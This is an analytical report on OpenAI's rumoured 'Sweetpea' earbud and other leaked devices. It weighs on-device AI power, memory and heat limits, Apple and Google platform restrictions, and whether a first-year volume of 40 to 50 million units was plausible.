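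The 3 watts may be too low an estimate for the leaked design. In *MNN-AECS*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or learned numbers, on three phones, which drew between 7.9 and 9.9 watts. Those figures cover the whole phone with its processor working hard, and a chip designed for AI could use less. It could also run more slowly, because a voice assistant only has to keep up with speech. In *EnerInfer*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) lowered the clock speeds of a phone's AI processor and memory, which cut the power those parts used by 44 percent. The model still produced more than ten tokens a second, while people speak fewer than three words a second. But even a chip that needed 300 milliwatts, a tenth of the figure in the example, would drain the battery in 37 minutes.

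People don't talk to an assistant continuously, so the energy used per answer is a fairer test. Ten seconds of work at 3 watts takes 30 joules. The example battery holds 666 joules, enough for 22 such answers with nothing left for music or calls. Longer exchanges use far more energy. In Huang and colleagues' test, 20 typed conversations used between 6,031 and 10,438 joules in total, or roughly 300 to 520 joules each, so the earbud's full battery would cover one or two of them.

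Using the cloud saves power even on a phone, which has a much larger battery. When Zou and colleagues had a phone polish text, running the model on the phone took at least 1.38 times as much power as sending the job to a data center.

### Why memory is the harder limit

A model also has to fit into memory. One with a billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs

1,000,000,000 × 4 bits = 4 billion bits, or 0.5 gigabytes,

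plus some room to keep track of the conversation. The processors in today's smart earbuds and hearing aids usually have a few megabytes on the chip, according to Bompani, Fariselli and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-based Neural Beamforming for Real-Time Speech Enhancement*. Itani, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Wireless Hearables With Programmable Speech AI Accelerators*, set a limit of 1.5 megabytes for the model in their own device. The billion-parameter model is more than 300 times too large for that.

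A phone-class chip would get around this by using separate memory chips, as phones do. These chips take up space and add to the cost, and a later report said that memory prices had pushed OpenAI toward a simpler version. The chips also use power. A standard language model must read nearly all its parameters from memory to produce each token, so generating ten tokens a second with the half-gigabyte model means reading about 5 gigabytes a second. Huang and colleagues found that moving this data, more than the arithmetic, limits how fast a phone can generate an answer.

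Compressing the model further has limited benefits. Guégain and Coignion tested six models at 2, 4 and 6 bits per parameter and found that 4 bits used the least energy per token on both phones. Going from 2 bits to 4 also roughly doubled the models' average scores on tests of reasoning, coding and factual accuracy. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters scored 88 percent higher on average than those with 1 to 1.7 billion. A language model small enough to run in an earbud would therefore give much weaker answers than ChatGPT gives from a data center.

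### AI that already runs in earbuds

Much smaller models do run well on devices worn at the ear. Itani and colleagues built a behind-the-ear prototype that removes background noise from speech. Its model takes up 299 kilobytes and processes each 6-millisecond slice of sound in 5.54 milliseconds, just fast enough to keep up with incoming sound. The AI chip draws 71.6 milliwatts, and the Bluetooth chip, microphones and speaker add about 10 milliwatts. In a 28-person study, listeners rated its output above both the unprocessed sound and the output of an earlier model designed for such devices.

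Bompani and colleagues reduced power use further with a system that uses six microphones to pick out a voice. It averages 45.9 milliwatts and switches off most of its processing when nobody is speaking. They estimate that it could run for up to 20 hours on a 100 milliamp-hour battery if someone is speaking 30 percent of the time. They trained and tested the models on simulated rooms, so performance on a busy street could be worse.

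The electronics company Anker announced a chip called Thus in April 2026, with the first earbuds due a month later, according to Android Authority's *Anker raises the bar for on-device AI with a hugely optimized chip* (2026). The chip does its calculations inside the memory that holds the model, which avoids most of the data transfer between memory and processor. Anker says it can run models with "several million parameters", according to Particle.news' *Anker Unveils Thus, a Compute-in-Memory AI Chip for Soundcore Earbuds*. Anker uses these models to make calls clearer, and *Anker Thus*, a page from its audio brand Soundcore, advertises 20 voice commands that work without the cloud. A model of that size is hundreds of times too small to be even a modest chatbot.

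Larger wearables have more room. In March, Qualcomm (2026) announced a chip for watches, pins and pendants, and said the chip can run models of up to a billion parameters. Android Authority reported that the company's upper limit was two billion, at up to ten tokens a second. Qualcomm promises battery life of several days, but gives no figure for a device running such a model. Its list of products does not include earbuds.

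The mixed design in Saleem's article therefore looks sound. Sweetpea could handle noise, wake phrases and simple commands on the device and send questions to OpenAI's servers. It wouldn't need a 2-nanometer phone chip for that, so either the leaker was wrong about the chip or OpenAI wanted the device to do more demanding work in short bursts.

### What a larger body would change

Wareable argued that moving the hardware behind the ear would allow a larger battery, help with heat and leave the ear canal free. A larger battery would make the device last longer. Itani and colleagues fitted a 300 milliamp-hour pack into their prototype, six times the capacity of the battery in the example. If the egg held the main chip, it could have a battery like the one in an AirPods case. The table applies the same illustrative 3 watts to each battery.

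| Battery | Energy | Running time at 3 W | Ten-second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example earbud, 50 mAh | 0.185 Wh | 3.7 minutes | 22 |
| AirPods Pro 3 earbud (MacRumors) | 0.221 Wh | 4.4 minutes | 26 |
| Behind-the-ear prototype (Itani and colleagues) | 1.155 Wh | 23 minutes | 138 |
| AirPods Pro 3 case (MacRumors) | 1.334 Wh | 27 minutes | 160 |

More than a hundred short answers would be enough for most people for a day, if the device did nothing else. A phone-class chip could therefore conceivably work in a behind-the-ear capsule or an egg if it stayed in sleep mode nearly all the time. The drawing fits the capsule better because it shows the main board alongside parts that have to touch skin.

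Heat would also keep the chip from running for long. Zou and colleagues say the back of a phone should get no hotter than 42°C, and a phone has far more surface than an earpiece. Suppose a capsule has 10 square centimeters of surface and loses about 10 watts per square meter for every degree above the air temperature, a typical rate in a still room. At 30 milliwatts, it would settle 3 degrees above room temperature. At 3 watts, it would have to be 300 degrees above room temperature to shed the heat, so the chip would have to slow down or stop long before that. A short burst is much easier to absorb because 30 joules would warm a 10-gram aluminum body by only about 3 degrees. Samsung says the Exynos 2600 has a new part that carries heat out of the chip more easily, but in an earpiece that heat would still end up next to the wearer's skin.

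Comfort is harder to judge, because the leaked details included no weight and, in the passages quoted, no explanation of what would hold the capsules in place. For comparison, an AirPods Pro 3 earbud weighs 5.55 grams. Leaving the ear canal open may be more comfortable over a whole day, but it lets in street noise, and Gizmodo noted that noise cancellation is one of the main reasons people like earbuds. Itani and colleagues' prototype has a small speaker that goes into the canal. If Sweetpea had one too, it would be harder to reconcile with the statement by OpenAI's side in court that its first product would not be an "in-ear device".

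### What Apple and Google would allow

Unless Sweetpea had its own mobile connection, it would depend on a phone running Apple's or Google's software, and both companies have their own earbuds and assistants. Ordinary Bluetooth headsets can play an iPhone's sound, act as its microphone and open Siri at the press of a button, but Apple has kept some of the more convenient features for its own products.

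AirPods pair when their owner holds them near an iPhone, while other earbuds have usually required a trip to the settings menu or a separate app. MacRumors' *iOS 26.3 Brings AirPods-Like Pairing to Third-Party Devices* (2025) explains that the European Union's Digital Markets Act now obliges Apple to give other companies' accessories the same access to iPhone features as its own. The European Commission requires Apple to provide this access for free, and its list of features includes pairing by proximity and automatic connection to Wi-Fi networks saved on the iPhone.

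*EU iPhone Users Get AirPods-Like Pairing and Notification Forwarding for Third-Party Wearables* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that manufacturers could test the new pairing in iOS 26.3, and that EU users got it with iOS 26.5 in May 2026, along with notification forwarding to other companies' wearables. Forwarding matters more than pairing for an AI earbud, because an assistant that is supposed to judge when to interrupt has to know which notifications have arrived. Apple made these changes for users in the EU, so an OpenAI earbud sold in the United States could not count on them.

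Background access is a more serious problem. iOS suspends most apps soon after the user leaves them, unless they are doing something such as playing audio or communicating with a Bluetooth accessory. A background app also generally cannot start recording from the iPhone's microphone on its own. OpenAI could work around part of this by having the earbud listen for a wake phrase and then contact the ChatGPT app over Bluetooth. The app would still have no general ability to send texts, change settings or operate other apps.

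The reported Siri chip makes sense as a way around that. It could open Siri over Bluetooth, as if the wearer had pressed a button, and then send it a spoken command through the microphone channel. The leaker did not explain the method, so this is only one possibility. With any such method, the earbud could do no more on the iPhone than Siri can, and Apple, whose AirPods the earbud is meant to replace, could break the method with a software update.

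Android is somewhat more open. Steven Aquino, quoted in *iOS 26.3* (2025), noted that Google's Fast Pair offers similar pairing for other companies' accessories. Users can also choose another app as their default assistant, though Google still decides what that assistant may do.

OpenAI could avoid some of these limits by building a device that connects directly to the mobile network, as Gizmodo's reading of the chip would imply. Qualcomm's wearable chip supports a low-power form of 5G for this purpose. But The Decoder's list of labels from the Sweetpea drawing does not include a modem, and a chip for commanding Siri would be of little use in a device designed to work without an iPhone.

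## Whether 40 to 50 million units in a year was plausible

OpenAI could plausibly have asked a factory to plan for the leaked range of 40 to 50 million units, but that range was very optimistic as a forecast of how many earbuds people would buy in a year.

### Capacity, shipments and sales

A contract manufacturer reserves production capacity when it sets aside machines, floor space and workers for a product. Shipments are the units sent to shops and distributors, and sales are the units customers buy. These three numbers can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, Foxconn might reserve capacity for 45 million earbuds, OpenAI might ship 18 million, and customers might buy 12 million. A leaked figure of 45 million would then be accurate for capacity but almost four times the number sold.

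The reports used the figure in these ways:

| What the figure counts | Reports |
|---|---|
| Not specified | Smart Pikachu; The Decoder |
| Units produced | SoundGuys; Tom's Guide, on the leak |
| Units shipped | Cult of Mac; Windows Central; Nystedt; Tom's Guide, after Davos |
| Units sold | Wccftech; Shibu; TechSpot |

None of the reports presented the 40 to 50 million figure as reserved manufacturing capacity. That interpretation fits the leak best, though, because Smart Pikachu's other manufacturing claims were about what Foxconn had to prepare for.

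### Comparison with earbuds and other new devices

Market research firms usually count shipments to shops and distributors, so it is fairest to treat the leaked figure as shipments too. The research firm Canalys publishes yearly estimates for true wireless earbuds, which have no cable between the two sides. IDC's *Worldwide Wearable Device Market, Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that smart glasses will make up 2.1 percent of about 625 million wearables in 2026, or roughly 13 million pairs. Apple gave a total for the original iPhone but has never published first-year figures for the Apple Watch or AirPods, so those two rows are rough analyst estimates. The Humane figure comes from a June 2024 New York Times report and counts orders.

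| Product | Period | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetpea, as leaked | First year | 40 to 50 million |
| All true wireless earbuds (Canalys) | 2024 | 331.6 million |
| Apple's earbuds, including its Beats brand (Canalys) | 2024 | 76.5 million |
| Samsung's earbuds (Canalys) | 2024 | 28.2 million |
| Xiaomi's earbuds (Canalys) | 2024 | 26.0 million |
| AirPods | 2017, first full year | About 15 million |
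| Smart glasses (IDC) | 2026, forecast | About 13 million |
| Apple Watch | First year, from April 2015 | About 12 million |
| Original iPhone | First year, from June 2007 | 6.1 million |
| Humane AI Pin | To April 2024 | About 10,000 |

Selling 40 to 50 million units would have given OpenAI 12 to 15 percent of the 2024 earbud market and made it the world's second-largest earbud maker, with one model in its first year of selling hardware. Its volume would have been more than half of Apple's. Samsung and Xiaomi reached their positions with several models each, shops in many countries, and phones to sell with the earbuds. Xiaomi's increase of 9.5 million pairs in 2024 was the largest among the leading brands.

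The earbud market was also growing too slowly to absorb another 40 to 50 million units a year. In PhoneArena's *Apple's wireless earbuds market supremacy is only getting more and more impressive* (2026), the research firm Smart Analytics Global put shipments at 334 million in 2025 and forecast 344 million for 2026 and nearly 350 million for 2027. Even if every additional pair sold in 2026 had been a Sweetpea, OpenAI would have needed at least 30 million buyers who would otherwise have chosen another brand or bought none.

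Most of those buyers would have had to come from the expensive end of the market. According to the same firm, AirPods made up 23 percent of earbud shipments in the first quarter of 2026 but 44 percent of revenue, so the average pair brought in about 2.6 times as much as the average pair from other brands. Earbuds with parts that cost nearly as much as a phone's could not compete on price with the cheap models that make up much of the remaining volume, so they would have had to win over people who now buy AirPods.

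Sweetpea's design might have helped sales a little. A device that rests behind the ear would probably count as an open earbud, the kind that leaves the ear canal open, and these are the fastest-growing part of the market. ICTbusiness reported that shipments of open earbuds rose 69 percent in a year to more than 10 million in the third quarter of 2025. But that is about 40 million a year, so Sweetpea alone would have had to match the shipments of all open earbud makers combined. Apple shipped 18.9 million earbuds of all kinds in that quarter, according to Omdia's *OWS Crosses 10 Million Unit Milestone as TWS Market Pivots*.

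Smart glasses show how fast sales of an AI wearable have grown. Qualcomm's Cristiano Amon told Axios in January 2026 that companies were shipping around 10 million AI glasses a year and that the rate would probably reach 100 million that year or the next. Qualcomm sells chips to the companies that make these devices, so Amon had a reason to be optimistic. IDC's later forecast implies about 25 million pairs in 2030. Meta, which made 78 percent of the glasses shipped in the second quarter of 2026, has been selling them since 2021.

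### What the target required of users and of OpenAI

Shibu set the figure against ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which makes it look more modest:

800 million ÷ 50 million = 16

800 million ÷ 40 million = 20

To sell 40 to 50 million units in a year, OpenAI would have needed one in every 16 to 20 weekly ChatGPT users to buy the device. Companies seldom launch a first product everywhere at once. If only half of ChatGPT's users lived in countries where the earbuds were on sale, one in every 8 to 10 of them would have had to buy. Many of them use ChatGPT for free and are used to getting it on a phone or laptop they already own.

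Parts are the other large number. The leaker said only that the bill of materials was "closer to a phone BOM", so any dollar figure is a guess. At an illustrative $200 a unit, the middle of the range would require

45 million × $200 = $9 billion

of components, before assembly, shipping, advertising and repairs. Apple charges $249 for the AirPods Pro 3. If OpenAI had matched that price, it would have had $49 a unit left to cover everything else, including the shops' share. A higher price would have improved the margin and reduced the number of buyers.

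OpenAI would have recovered much of the $9 billion if the earbuds had sold. If it had built 45 million and sold 15 million, the unsold units would have contained $6 billion of parts. Engadget's *Smart speakers could help OpenAI lose even more money* (2026) cites leaked financial documents in which OpenAI's losses were $5.09 billion in 2024 and $38.5 billion in 2025. The company could raise enough money to take such a risk, but its losses gave it good reason to start with a smaller order and build more if demand was strong. It could have done so by reserving capacity for 45 million units and ordering far fewer.

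### Altman's 100 million devices

Eight months before the leak, Altman told staff that OpenAI would reach 100 million devices faster than any company had reached that number with "something new", according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's AI Product 'Third Core Device' After MacBook and iPhone*. The Independent reported that he also told employees the device would add $1 trillion to OpenAI's value.

The leaked range fits that ambition closely. OpenAI would reach 100 million units in two years at 50 million a year, or in two and a half years at 40 million. Apple announced in October 2012 that it had sold 100 million iPads in two and a half years, and the iPhone had taken much longer to reach that number. A planner at OpenAI who took Altman's aim seriously and used the iPad as a benchmark would have arrived at roughly 40 to 50 million a year.

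This makes it more credible that OpenAI had such a forecast and passed it to Foxconn. But the Journal had published Altman's remark, so anyone could have done the same division. The 100 million target that TechNode relayed in September 2025 may have started that way. Public evidence doesn't show whether the Sweetpea range came from a planning document or from Altman's quote. Either way, the remark isn't evidence of demand, and Altman made it before OpenAI had a final design.

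The Independent compared Altman's goal with the growth of ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. That growth is a poor guide to hardware sales because ChatGPT was free and needed only a web browser, and OpenAI could add users without making and shipping a product to each one.

### Why OpenAI wanted to sell so many

OpenAI reaches most of its users through other companies' devices and software. *OpenAI aims to ship its first device in 2026*, a January 2026 article, argued that with its own device OpenAI could gain more control over distribution and offer features made for that hardware. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman considered Apple, not Google, Meta or Amazon, OpenAI's greatest long-term rival.

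Personal data is another reason. Fortune pointed out that Google already has a huge amount of it from Android, Gmail, Maps, YouTube and Search. A device that people keep with them all day could give OpenAI some of the same knowledge about their lives, if they allowed it. Jitesh Ubrani, who directs IDC's tracking of device shipments, told Engadget that AI "can't just be locked in a browser" and has to understand the world around its user, which a company like OpenAI needs hardware to do.

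These are good reasons to want tens of millions of customers, because a niche gadget would leave OpenAI as dependent on phones as before. But an earbud is an odd way to end that dependence, because it would probably have needed a phone to work.

Profit on the device itself was probably not the main attraction. Ubrani doubted that any of the large companies make money on smart speakers and said the companies use them to bring people into their ecosystems. Amazon sold most of its Echo speakers at cost. The division that included Echo and the Alexa assistant lost $3 billion in the first quarter of 2022, according to a Business Insider report cited by Engadget, and most Alexa requests were for things like music and the weather, which earned Amazon little or nothing. OpenAI had one advantage, since it already sold subscriptions to its assistant. But every long conversation with an earbud that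 relied on the cloud would use OpenAI's computing power.

In *OpenAI commences pivot to AI hardware*, Futuresource Consulting analyst Simon Forrest (2026) wrote that the leaked figure, if true, implied a mass-market strategy and not a limited pilot. Forrest thought that OpenAI's large and engaged user base could help with early adoption, and that something like a hearing aid would make sense for an AI that people talk to. But Forrest did not endorse the figure, and cited the Humane pin and the Rabbit R1, another AI gadget, as warnings.

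Foxconn could probably have built that many. The middle of the range is 3.75 million units a month, and Foxconn has assembled iPhones in larger numbers for years. If Smart Pikachu was right that Foxconn had just lost its AirPods work to Luxshare, it also had recent experience with earbuds and perhaps idle production lines. The main chip might have been harder to supply, because Samsung would have had to make tens of millions with a new manufacturing process in the product's first year.

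### What stood in the way

Much of the skepticism concerned Apple. Shibu noted that AirPods and Samsung's Galaxy Buds are already closely tied to their makers' operating systems. He also said OpenAI would have to persuade people to carry and charge another device. *OpenAI aims to ship its first device in 2026* likewise expected OpenAI to struggle to replace AirPods without strong integration. Forrest thought OpenAI could either fit its device neatly into both the Apple and Android systems while offering something unique, or build an earpiece that works without a phone. Fitting into both systems would have required Apple's and Google's cooperation, and working without a phone would have strained an earpiece's small battery.

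OpenAI also had no shops or repair service. It could have sold the earbuds online and through existing retailers, and paid another company to handle repairs, but it would have had to arrange this at very large scale by September. If 2 percent of 45 million earbuds had developed a fault in the first year, OpenAI would have had to repair or replace 900,000. Apple built its stores and service network over many years, and its new products still started at much lower volumes.

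Ubrani told Engadget that "creating the device is not hard", but that reaching mass scale is much harder because established companies are already there. This was in 2026, after reports had named a smart speaker as OpenAI's first product, and the leaked volume would have been even less realistic for a speaker. IDC counted more than 100 million smart speakers and displays shipped in 2022, followed by declines of 16.3, 11.8 and 6.7 percent, with another 9.6 percent expected in 2026. Starting from 100 million, that gives

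100 million × 0.837 × 0.882 × 0.933 × 0.904 ≈ 62 million

for 2026. A speaker that shipped 40 to 50 million would have accounted for between two thirds and four fifths of that market.

In May 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo gave a much lower forecast for another OpenAI device, a planned phone. He wrote that shipments could reach around 30 million in 2027 and 2028 combined if development stayed on track, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Reportedly Building an AI Phone* (2026). That averages about 15 million a year for a product that people already know they need. Kuo's forecast may also be wrong, but it suggests that an analyst who took OpenAI's hardware plans seriously did not assume that ChatGPT's users would buy 40 million devices in a year.

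A later supply-chain report on OpenAI's first device gave no volume figures. On 19 November 2026, IT之家's *供应链确认OpenAI首款AI硬件年底启动出货，立讯精密等中国厂商深度参与* (2026) relayed a story from National Business Daily, a mainland Chinese newspaper unrelated to Taiwan's Economic Daily. The newspaper's supply-chain sources said that shipments would start at the end of 2026 and that Luxshare, not Foxconn, would be the only assembler. The report did not specify whether "shipments" meant deliveries to customers or only units leaving the factory.

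## The pen, glasses and other devices OpenAI was said to be exploring

Sweetpea was one of at least seven kinds of device that leakers, analysts and reporters linked to OpenAI in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI confirmed only that it was working on more than one. In July 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Joanna Stern that a "family of devices" was "coming soon", but would not say what form they would take (Gangwar, 2026, *Not just one*). The details of individual products come from unnamed sources or from Ming-Chi Kuo's research among suppliers.

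### Gumdrop

Gumdrop, reportedly a pen-like device without a screen, first appeared in Smart Pikachu's post of 30 December 2025. Android Authority wondered whether "pen" was a typo for "pin". Within days the Economic Daily, citing people in the supply chain, reported that the device would have a microphone and a camera and would let users send handwritten notes straight to ChatGPT. Its report, which The Decoder relayed, gave a launch date of 2026 or 2027.

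The reports did not explain how the pen would read handwriting. It could photograph a finished page and have a model turn the picture into text, but anyone with a phone and the ChatGPT app can already do that. Some existing smart pens track the tip using a tiny camera and paper printed with a pattern of dots. This captures the writing as it happens, but the owner has to keep buying the special paper.

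According to Saleem's longer list of features, Gumdrop would be about the size of an iPod Shuffle, run OpenAI's models locally with help from the cloud, communicate with other Gumdrops, and be carried in a pocket or worn around the neck. Much of this matches the prototype Kuo described in May 2025, including the comparison to an iPod Shuffle. But an iPod Shuffle is much shorter than a pen, and Kuo's prototype relied on a phone or PC for computing. The press probably merged two sets of rumors into one product.

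Saleem also wrote that Gumdrop would not be a wearable, which is hard to reconcile with wearing it around the neck. Tang Tan had sworn that the prototype in Altman's video was neither in-ear nor wearable, so it could have been a pen carried in a pocket but not a pendant.

In early January several outlets presented Gumdrop as OpenAI's first device. Jing and Hsiao called it "inaugural", and an IBTimes UK headline included "First Is a Smart Pen". Later that month TechSpot described it as a second device, after the Sweetpea earbuds.

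The pen was later missing from the products that The Information listed in February and from the line-up in MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026), published in late July. OpenAI may have dropped it or turned it into something else. The Decoder linked Gumdrop to software bugs, privacy issues and missing cloud infrastructure that the Financial Times had reported in October 2025. But the Financial Times report came two months before the codename surfaced, so those problems may have concerned another prototype.

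### The home device and the lamp

Smart Pikachu's January leak also mentioned a "home style device" still under consideration. The leaker gave no codename, function or date for it. It was probably the screenless speaker that later reporting named as OpenAI's first product. The Information had reported in September 2025 that OpenAI was discussing such a speaker for late 2026 or early 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *Luxshare in talks with OpenAI to develop consumer device* (2025). If the home device was that speaker, the leaker knew about the eventual first product and ranked it behind the earbud. It is uncertain that they were the same device, partly because the leak was about Foxconn's work, while National Business Daily's sources said that Luxshare alone would assemble the first device.

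Reports also mentioned a smart lamp. On 20 February 2026 The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the plans, reported that more than 200 people at OpenAI were working on a family of devices that would include a speaker "and possibly smart glasses and a smart lamp". According to Heise, the team had built lamp prototypes, but it was unclear whether they would become products. Neither outlet gave a date for the lamp or explained what it would do. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) dropped the "possibly" and reported that OpenAI was developing the lamp and considering the glasses. In July, MacRumors still listed the lamp but warned that OpenAI could cancel some of its later products.

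### Glasses and the pendant

Altman and Ive told staff in May 2025 that their device would not be a pair of glasses. That applied to one product, and by September The Information had reported that OpenAI's ideas included glasses, a voice recorder, a wearable pin and the speaker, according to TechRadar's *These are the ChatGPT-powered AI devices that OpenAI might be working on*. TrendForce relayed a claim that the first device itself might be glasses, a pin or a recorder.

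In February 2026 a person involved in developing the glasses told The Information that mass production would not start before 2028. That firsthand knowledge makes this better evidence than a factory rumor. OpenAI would also be entering the market late. Heise noted that Meta already sold several models, that Google planned to present its first AI glasses in 2026, and that Apple's would reportedly follow in 2027. None of these reports described what OpenAI's glasses would do. The glasses would presumably answer questions about whatever the wearer is looking at, as Meta's already can.

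The pendant has a longer history in the rumors but less support as a product. Kuo's prototype of May 2025 could hang around the neck, and the pin on The Information's September list would have been a similar device. In July 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had "explored wearable products, including a pendant" (quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI's first device will be a portable speaker with a camera*, 2026). It gave no date, and "explored" suggests that OpenAI had tried out the idea but not scheduled a product. OpenAI had reason to hesitate, because Humane had raised $241 million before its pin flopped (Forlini and Herrera, *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, 2026).

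### The phone

In late April 2026 Kuo reported that OpenAI was developing a smartphone, with custom processors from MediaTek and Qualcomm and Luxshare as the only manufacturer. He based this on his own supply-chain research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly developing its own smartphone chips with MediaTek and Qualcomm*. Kuo called it an "AI agent phone", meaning that the owner would ask an AI agent to do a task instead of opening one app after another. Mass production would begin in 2028. Earlier reports had said OpenAI had no plans for a phone.

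About a week later, Kuo moved his forecast for mass production up to as early as the first half of 2027. He now thought MediaTek would probably be the sole chip supplier, with a customized version of its Dimensity 9600. Android Authority (2026) listed among the reported features two AI processors, which would let the phone handle vision and language at the same time, and an improved image processor, which would help its camera make sense of the surroundings. Kuo suggested that the schedule had moved up because of OpenAI's planned stock market listing and growing competition.

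Kuo's new date for mass production, the first half of 2027, is hard to reconcile with his first report, which said OpenAI would settle the specifications and suppliers only in late 2026 or early 2027. Either OpenAI brought those decisions forward or one of the reports was wrong. His volume estimates also changed. Fortune (2026) wrote that Kuo had first projected 300 to 400 million phones a year, which is more than Apple ships, but his May estimate was around 30 million for 2027 and 2028 combined. The larger number may have been a long-term ambition or an error in reporting his projection. Qualcomm's shares rose as much as 13 percent on the first report, although neither Qualcomm nor MediaTek confirmed it.

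Other reporting partly supports Kuo, but the evidence for some kind of mobile device is stronger than the evidence for the phone he described. People with knowledge of the matter told Fortune in July that OpenAI was working on an AI-powered smartphone replacement, though its first product might be simpler. Bloomberg reported a long-term plan for a mobile device "capable of replacing the smartphone". Such a device might not be a phone itself, and Altman and Ive had said they wanted to get people away from screens.

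### What each form makes possible

The products differ most in what they can sense and where they get their power. The table describes typical designs because few details of OpenAI's own have leaked.

| Form | What it picks up | Battery | Need for a phone | What bystanders notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earbud | The wearer's voice and nearby sound | Tiny, at the ear | Usually | What looks like an ordinary headset |
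| Pen | The page, and nearby speech | Small, in the barrel | Probably | A pen |
| Pendant or pin | The view from the chest, and conversation | Small, in the body of the device | Yes, unless it has its own modem | A visible object with an unclear purpose |
| Glasses | Roughly what the wearer sees and hears | Small, mostly in the arms | Usually | Glasses, with a camera that is easy to miss |
| Lamp or speaker | One room | Mains power or a large battery | Perhaps only for setup | A household object that may have a camera |
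| Phone | Location, messages and activity, plus a view when someone holds it up | Large | None | A raised phone, which most people recognize |

A phone has far more energy available than anything worn on the body. A typical phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, around 80 times as much as the example earbud's, and could supply the same illustrative 3 watts for five hours. Kuo argued for a phone on the grounds that only a smartphone captures its owner's full situation in real time, including location, activity and communication. That is true of data such as messages and calendars, but a phone's camera can't capture the room from inside a pocket, so glasses would be better for a question about an object on the table.

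The other attraction of a phone is control over the software. An earbud, pen or pendant that depends on an iPhone can do only what Apple permits. Kuo thinks OpenAI has to own both the operating system and the hardware to offer a complete agent. Curry, in *OpenAI's Rumored 'AI Agent Phone' Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected*, agreed that a phone would give OpenAI more control, but cited Amazon's Fire Phone and the HTC First, a phone built around Facebook, as proof that a popular service doesn't guarantee a popular phone.

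Always-on cameras and microphones create a problem for people nearby. "People wonder if an AI device is recording them or not," Elena Wagenmans, whose company makes an AI necklace without an always-on mode, told Forlini and Herrera. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point applies to most of these devices. A small light can show that a camera is running, as on Meta's glasses, but bystanders have to notice it and know what it means.

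A product for the home avoids several of these difficulties. It can plug into the wall and connect over Wi-Fi, and it isn't used around strangers in the street, although visitors may still object to it. However, it can gather little information about what its owner does elsewhere. For a company with no experience of selling hardware, that limitation may have been acceptable in a first product.

### Whether the counts describe the same list

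Two widely repeated reports put the number of OpenAI devices at about five, but the two totals cover different things, so neither confirms the other.

| Date | Reported by | Count | Products named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | IBTimes UK | Three | Pen, "to-go" audio device |
| 12 January 2026 | Smart Pikachu | Five by the end of 2028 | Sweetpea, pen, home device |
| July 2026 | Bloomberg | "Roughly five" | Speaker, smartphone replacement |
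| Late July 2026 | MacRumors | Five listed, no official total | Speaker, phone, glasses, lamp, possibly earbuds |

Smart Pikachu listed five devices that Foxconn had to prepare for, but did not describe two of them. Bloomberg listed five products that OpenAI had been developing, regardless of who would build them. The home device on one list and the speaker on the other could be the same product. If Kuo is right that Luxshare alone will make the phone, the phone was not among Foxconn's five. The lists probably overlap, but having five items each is not evidence that they are the same.

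The MacRumors line-up combines several reports with different sources, so its total of five is a coincidence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's first AI gadgets could be coming soon* also lists five, the rumored devices the site had heard most about.

### How a real prototype can be the wrong "first device"

According to Fortune's sources, io had little beyond concepts and early prototypes when OpenAI bought it, and was still scrambling to settle on a product strategy. With several products under way at once, a supplier handling earbud parts can truthfully report that the earbud exists, but the launch order depends on things like whether the software works, what the parts will cost next year and which product the executives like best.

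Some illustrative numbers show how much the word "first" adds. Suppose a leak has an 80 percent chance of describing a real prototype, and a real prototype has a 30 percent chance of going on sale before the others. The chance that the leak is right on both points is

0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or 24 percent.

One could reasonably believe that OpenAI is developing the earbud and still think it probably won't come first. Smart Pikachu's reason for ranking it first was that Ive's team had made Sweetpea a priority. That should raise the 30 percent somewhat, though the team's priorities could change.

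The word "first" is also ambiguous. In mid-July 2026 OpenAI started taking orders for the Codex Micro, a $230 keypad for people who use its coding agent, built with the keyboard maker Work Louder. No leaker had said a keypad would come first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's first hardware product is a $230 mini keypad for AI coding* (2026) called it OpenAI's first consumer hardware. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, classed it as a developer accessory and called the speaker io's first consumer product.

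That month, a source familiar with the plans told Forlini and Herrera that OpenAI had finalized the design of its first device and was still working on the others. In January, when Smart Pikachu said Sweetpea would come first, even people inside OpenAI may not have known for certain which device would ship first.

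## February 2026: a cheaper earbud, a court filing and a speaker

The leaker Smart Pikachu changed the description of Sweetpea less than four weeks after first publishing it. By 6 February 2026 Smart Pikachu was writing that OpenAI would sell the earbuds as Dime and begin with a simpler, cheaper version that year. Three days later an OpenAI vice president told a court under oath that the company's first device would not ship before the end of February 2027.

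### The name Dime

The new name supposedly came from a patent filing. Android Authority's *OpenAI may turn on a Dime* (2026) described the filing as "linked to OpenAI" and said it had recently become public in China. Saleem's *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" Earbuds To Be Sold Under The Consumer Name "Dime"* said that OpenAI itself had filed it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI patent leak reveals its first gadget may be AI earbuds* (2026) also relied on the leaker. None of the three articles gave a filing number or the applicant's name as it appeared on the document, so readers could not look up the filing, and the public evidence does not establish who filed it.

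It is also odd for a patent to reveal a product's name. A patent covers an invention or the look of an object, and applicants usually describe it in general terms, such as "wearable audio device". Companies protect product names with trademarks. The same Chinese agency handles both, so Smart Pikachu may have seen a trademark application and called it a patent.

Even an applicant's name might not have settled the matter, because technology companies sometimes file through little-known entities to keep a product name secret. In the iyO case, the trademark suit over the name "io", iyO found eight applications from an entity called Weynorth Limited for computer hardware marks that closely resembled both iyO's and the one in OpenAI's May 2025 announcement. iyO asked for documents about Weynorth, and OpenAI's side objected without saying whether it had any connection to the entity. At a hearing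 in April 2026, lawyers for OpenAI's side said the applications had been abandoned four days earlier, according to the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. That doesn't prove that Weynorth was acting for OpenAI.

That spring, OpenAI's lawyers also told the court that the company had replaced "io" with a different mark. The order does not give the new name. It could be Dime, but OpenAI has never publicly confirmed that.

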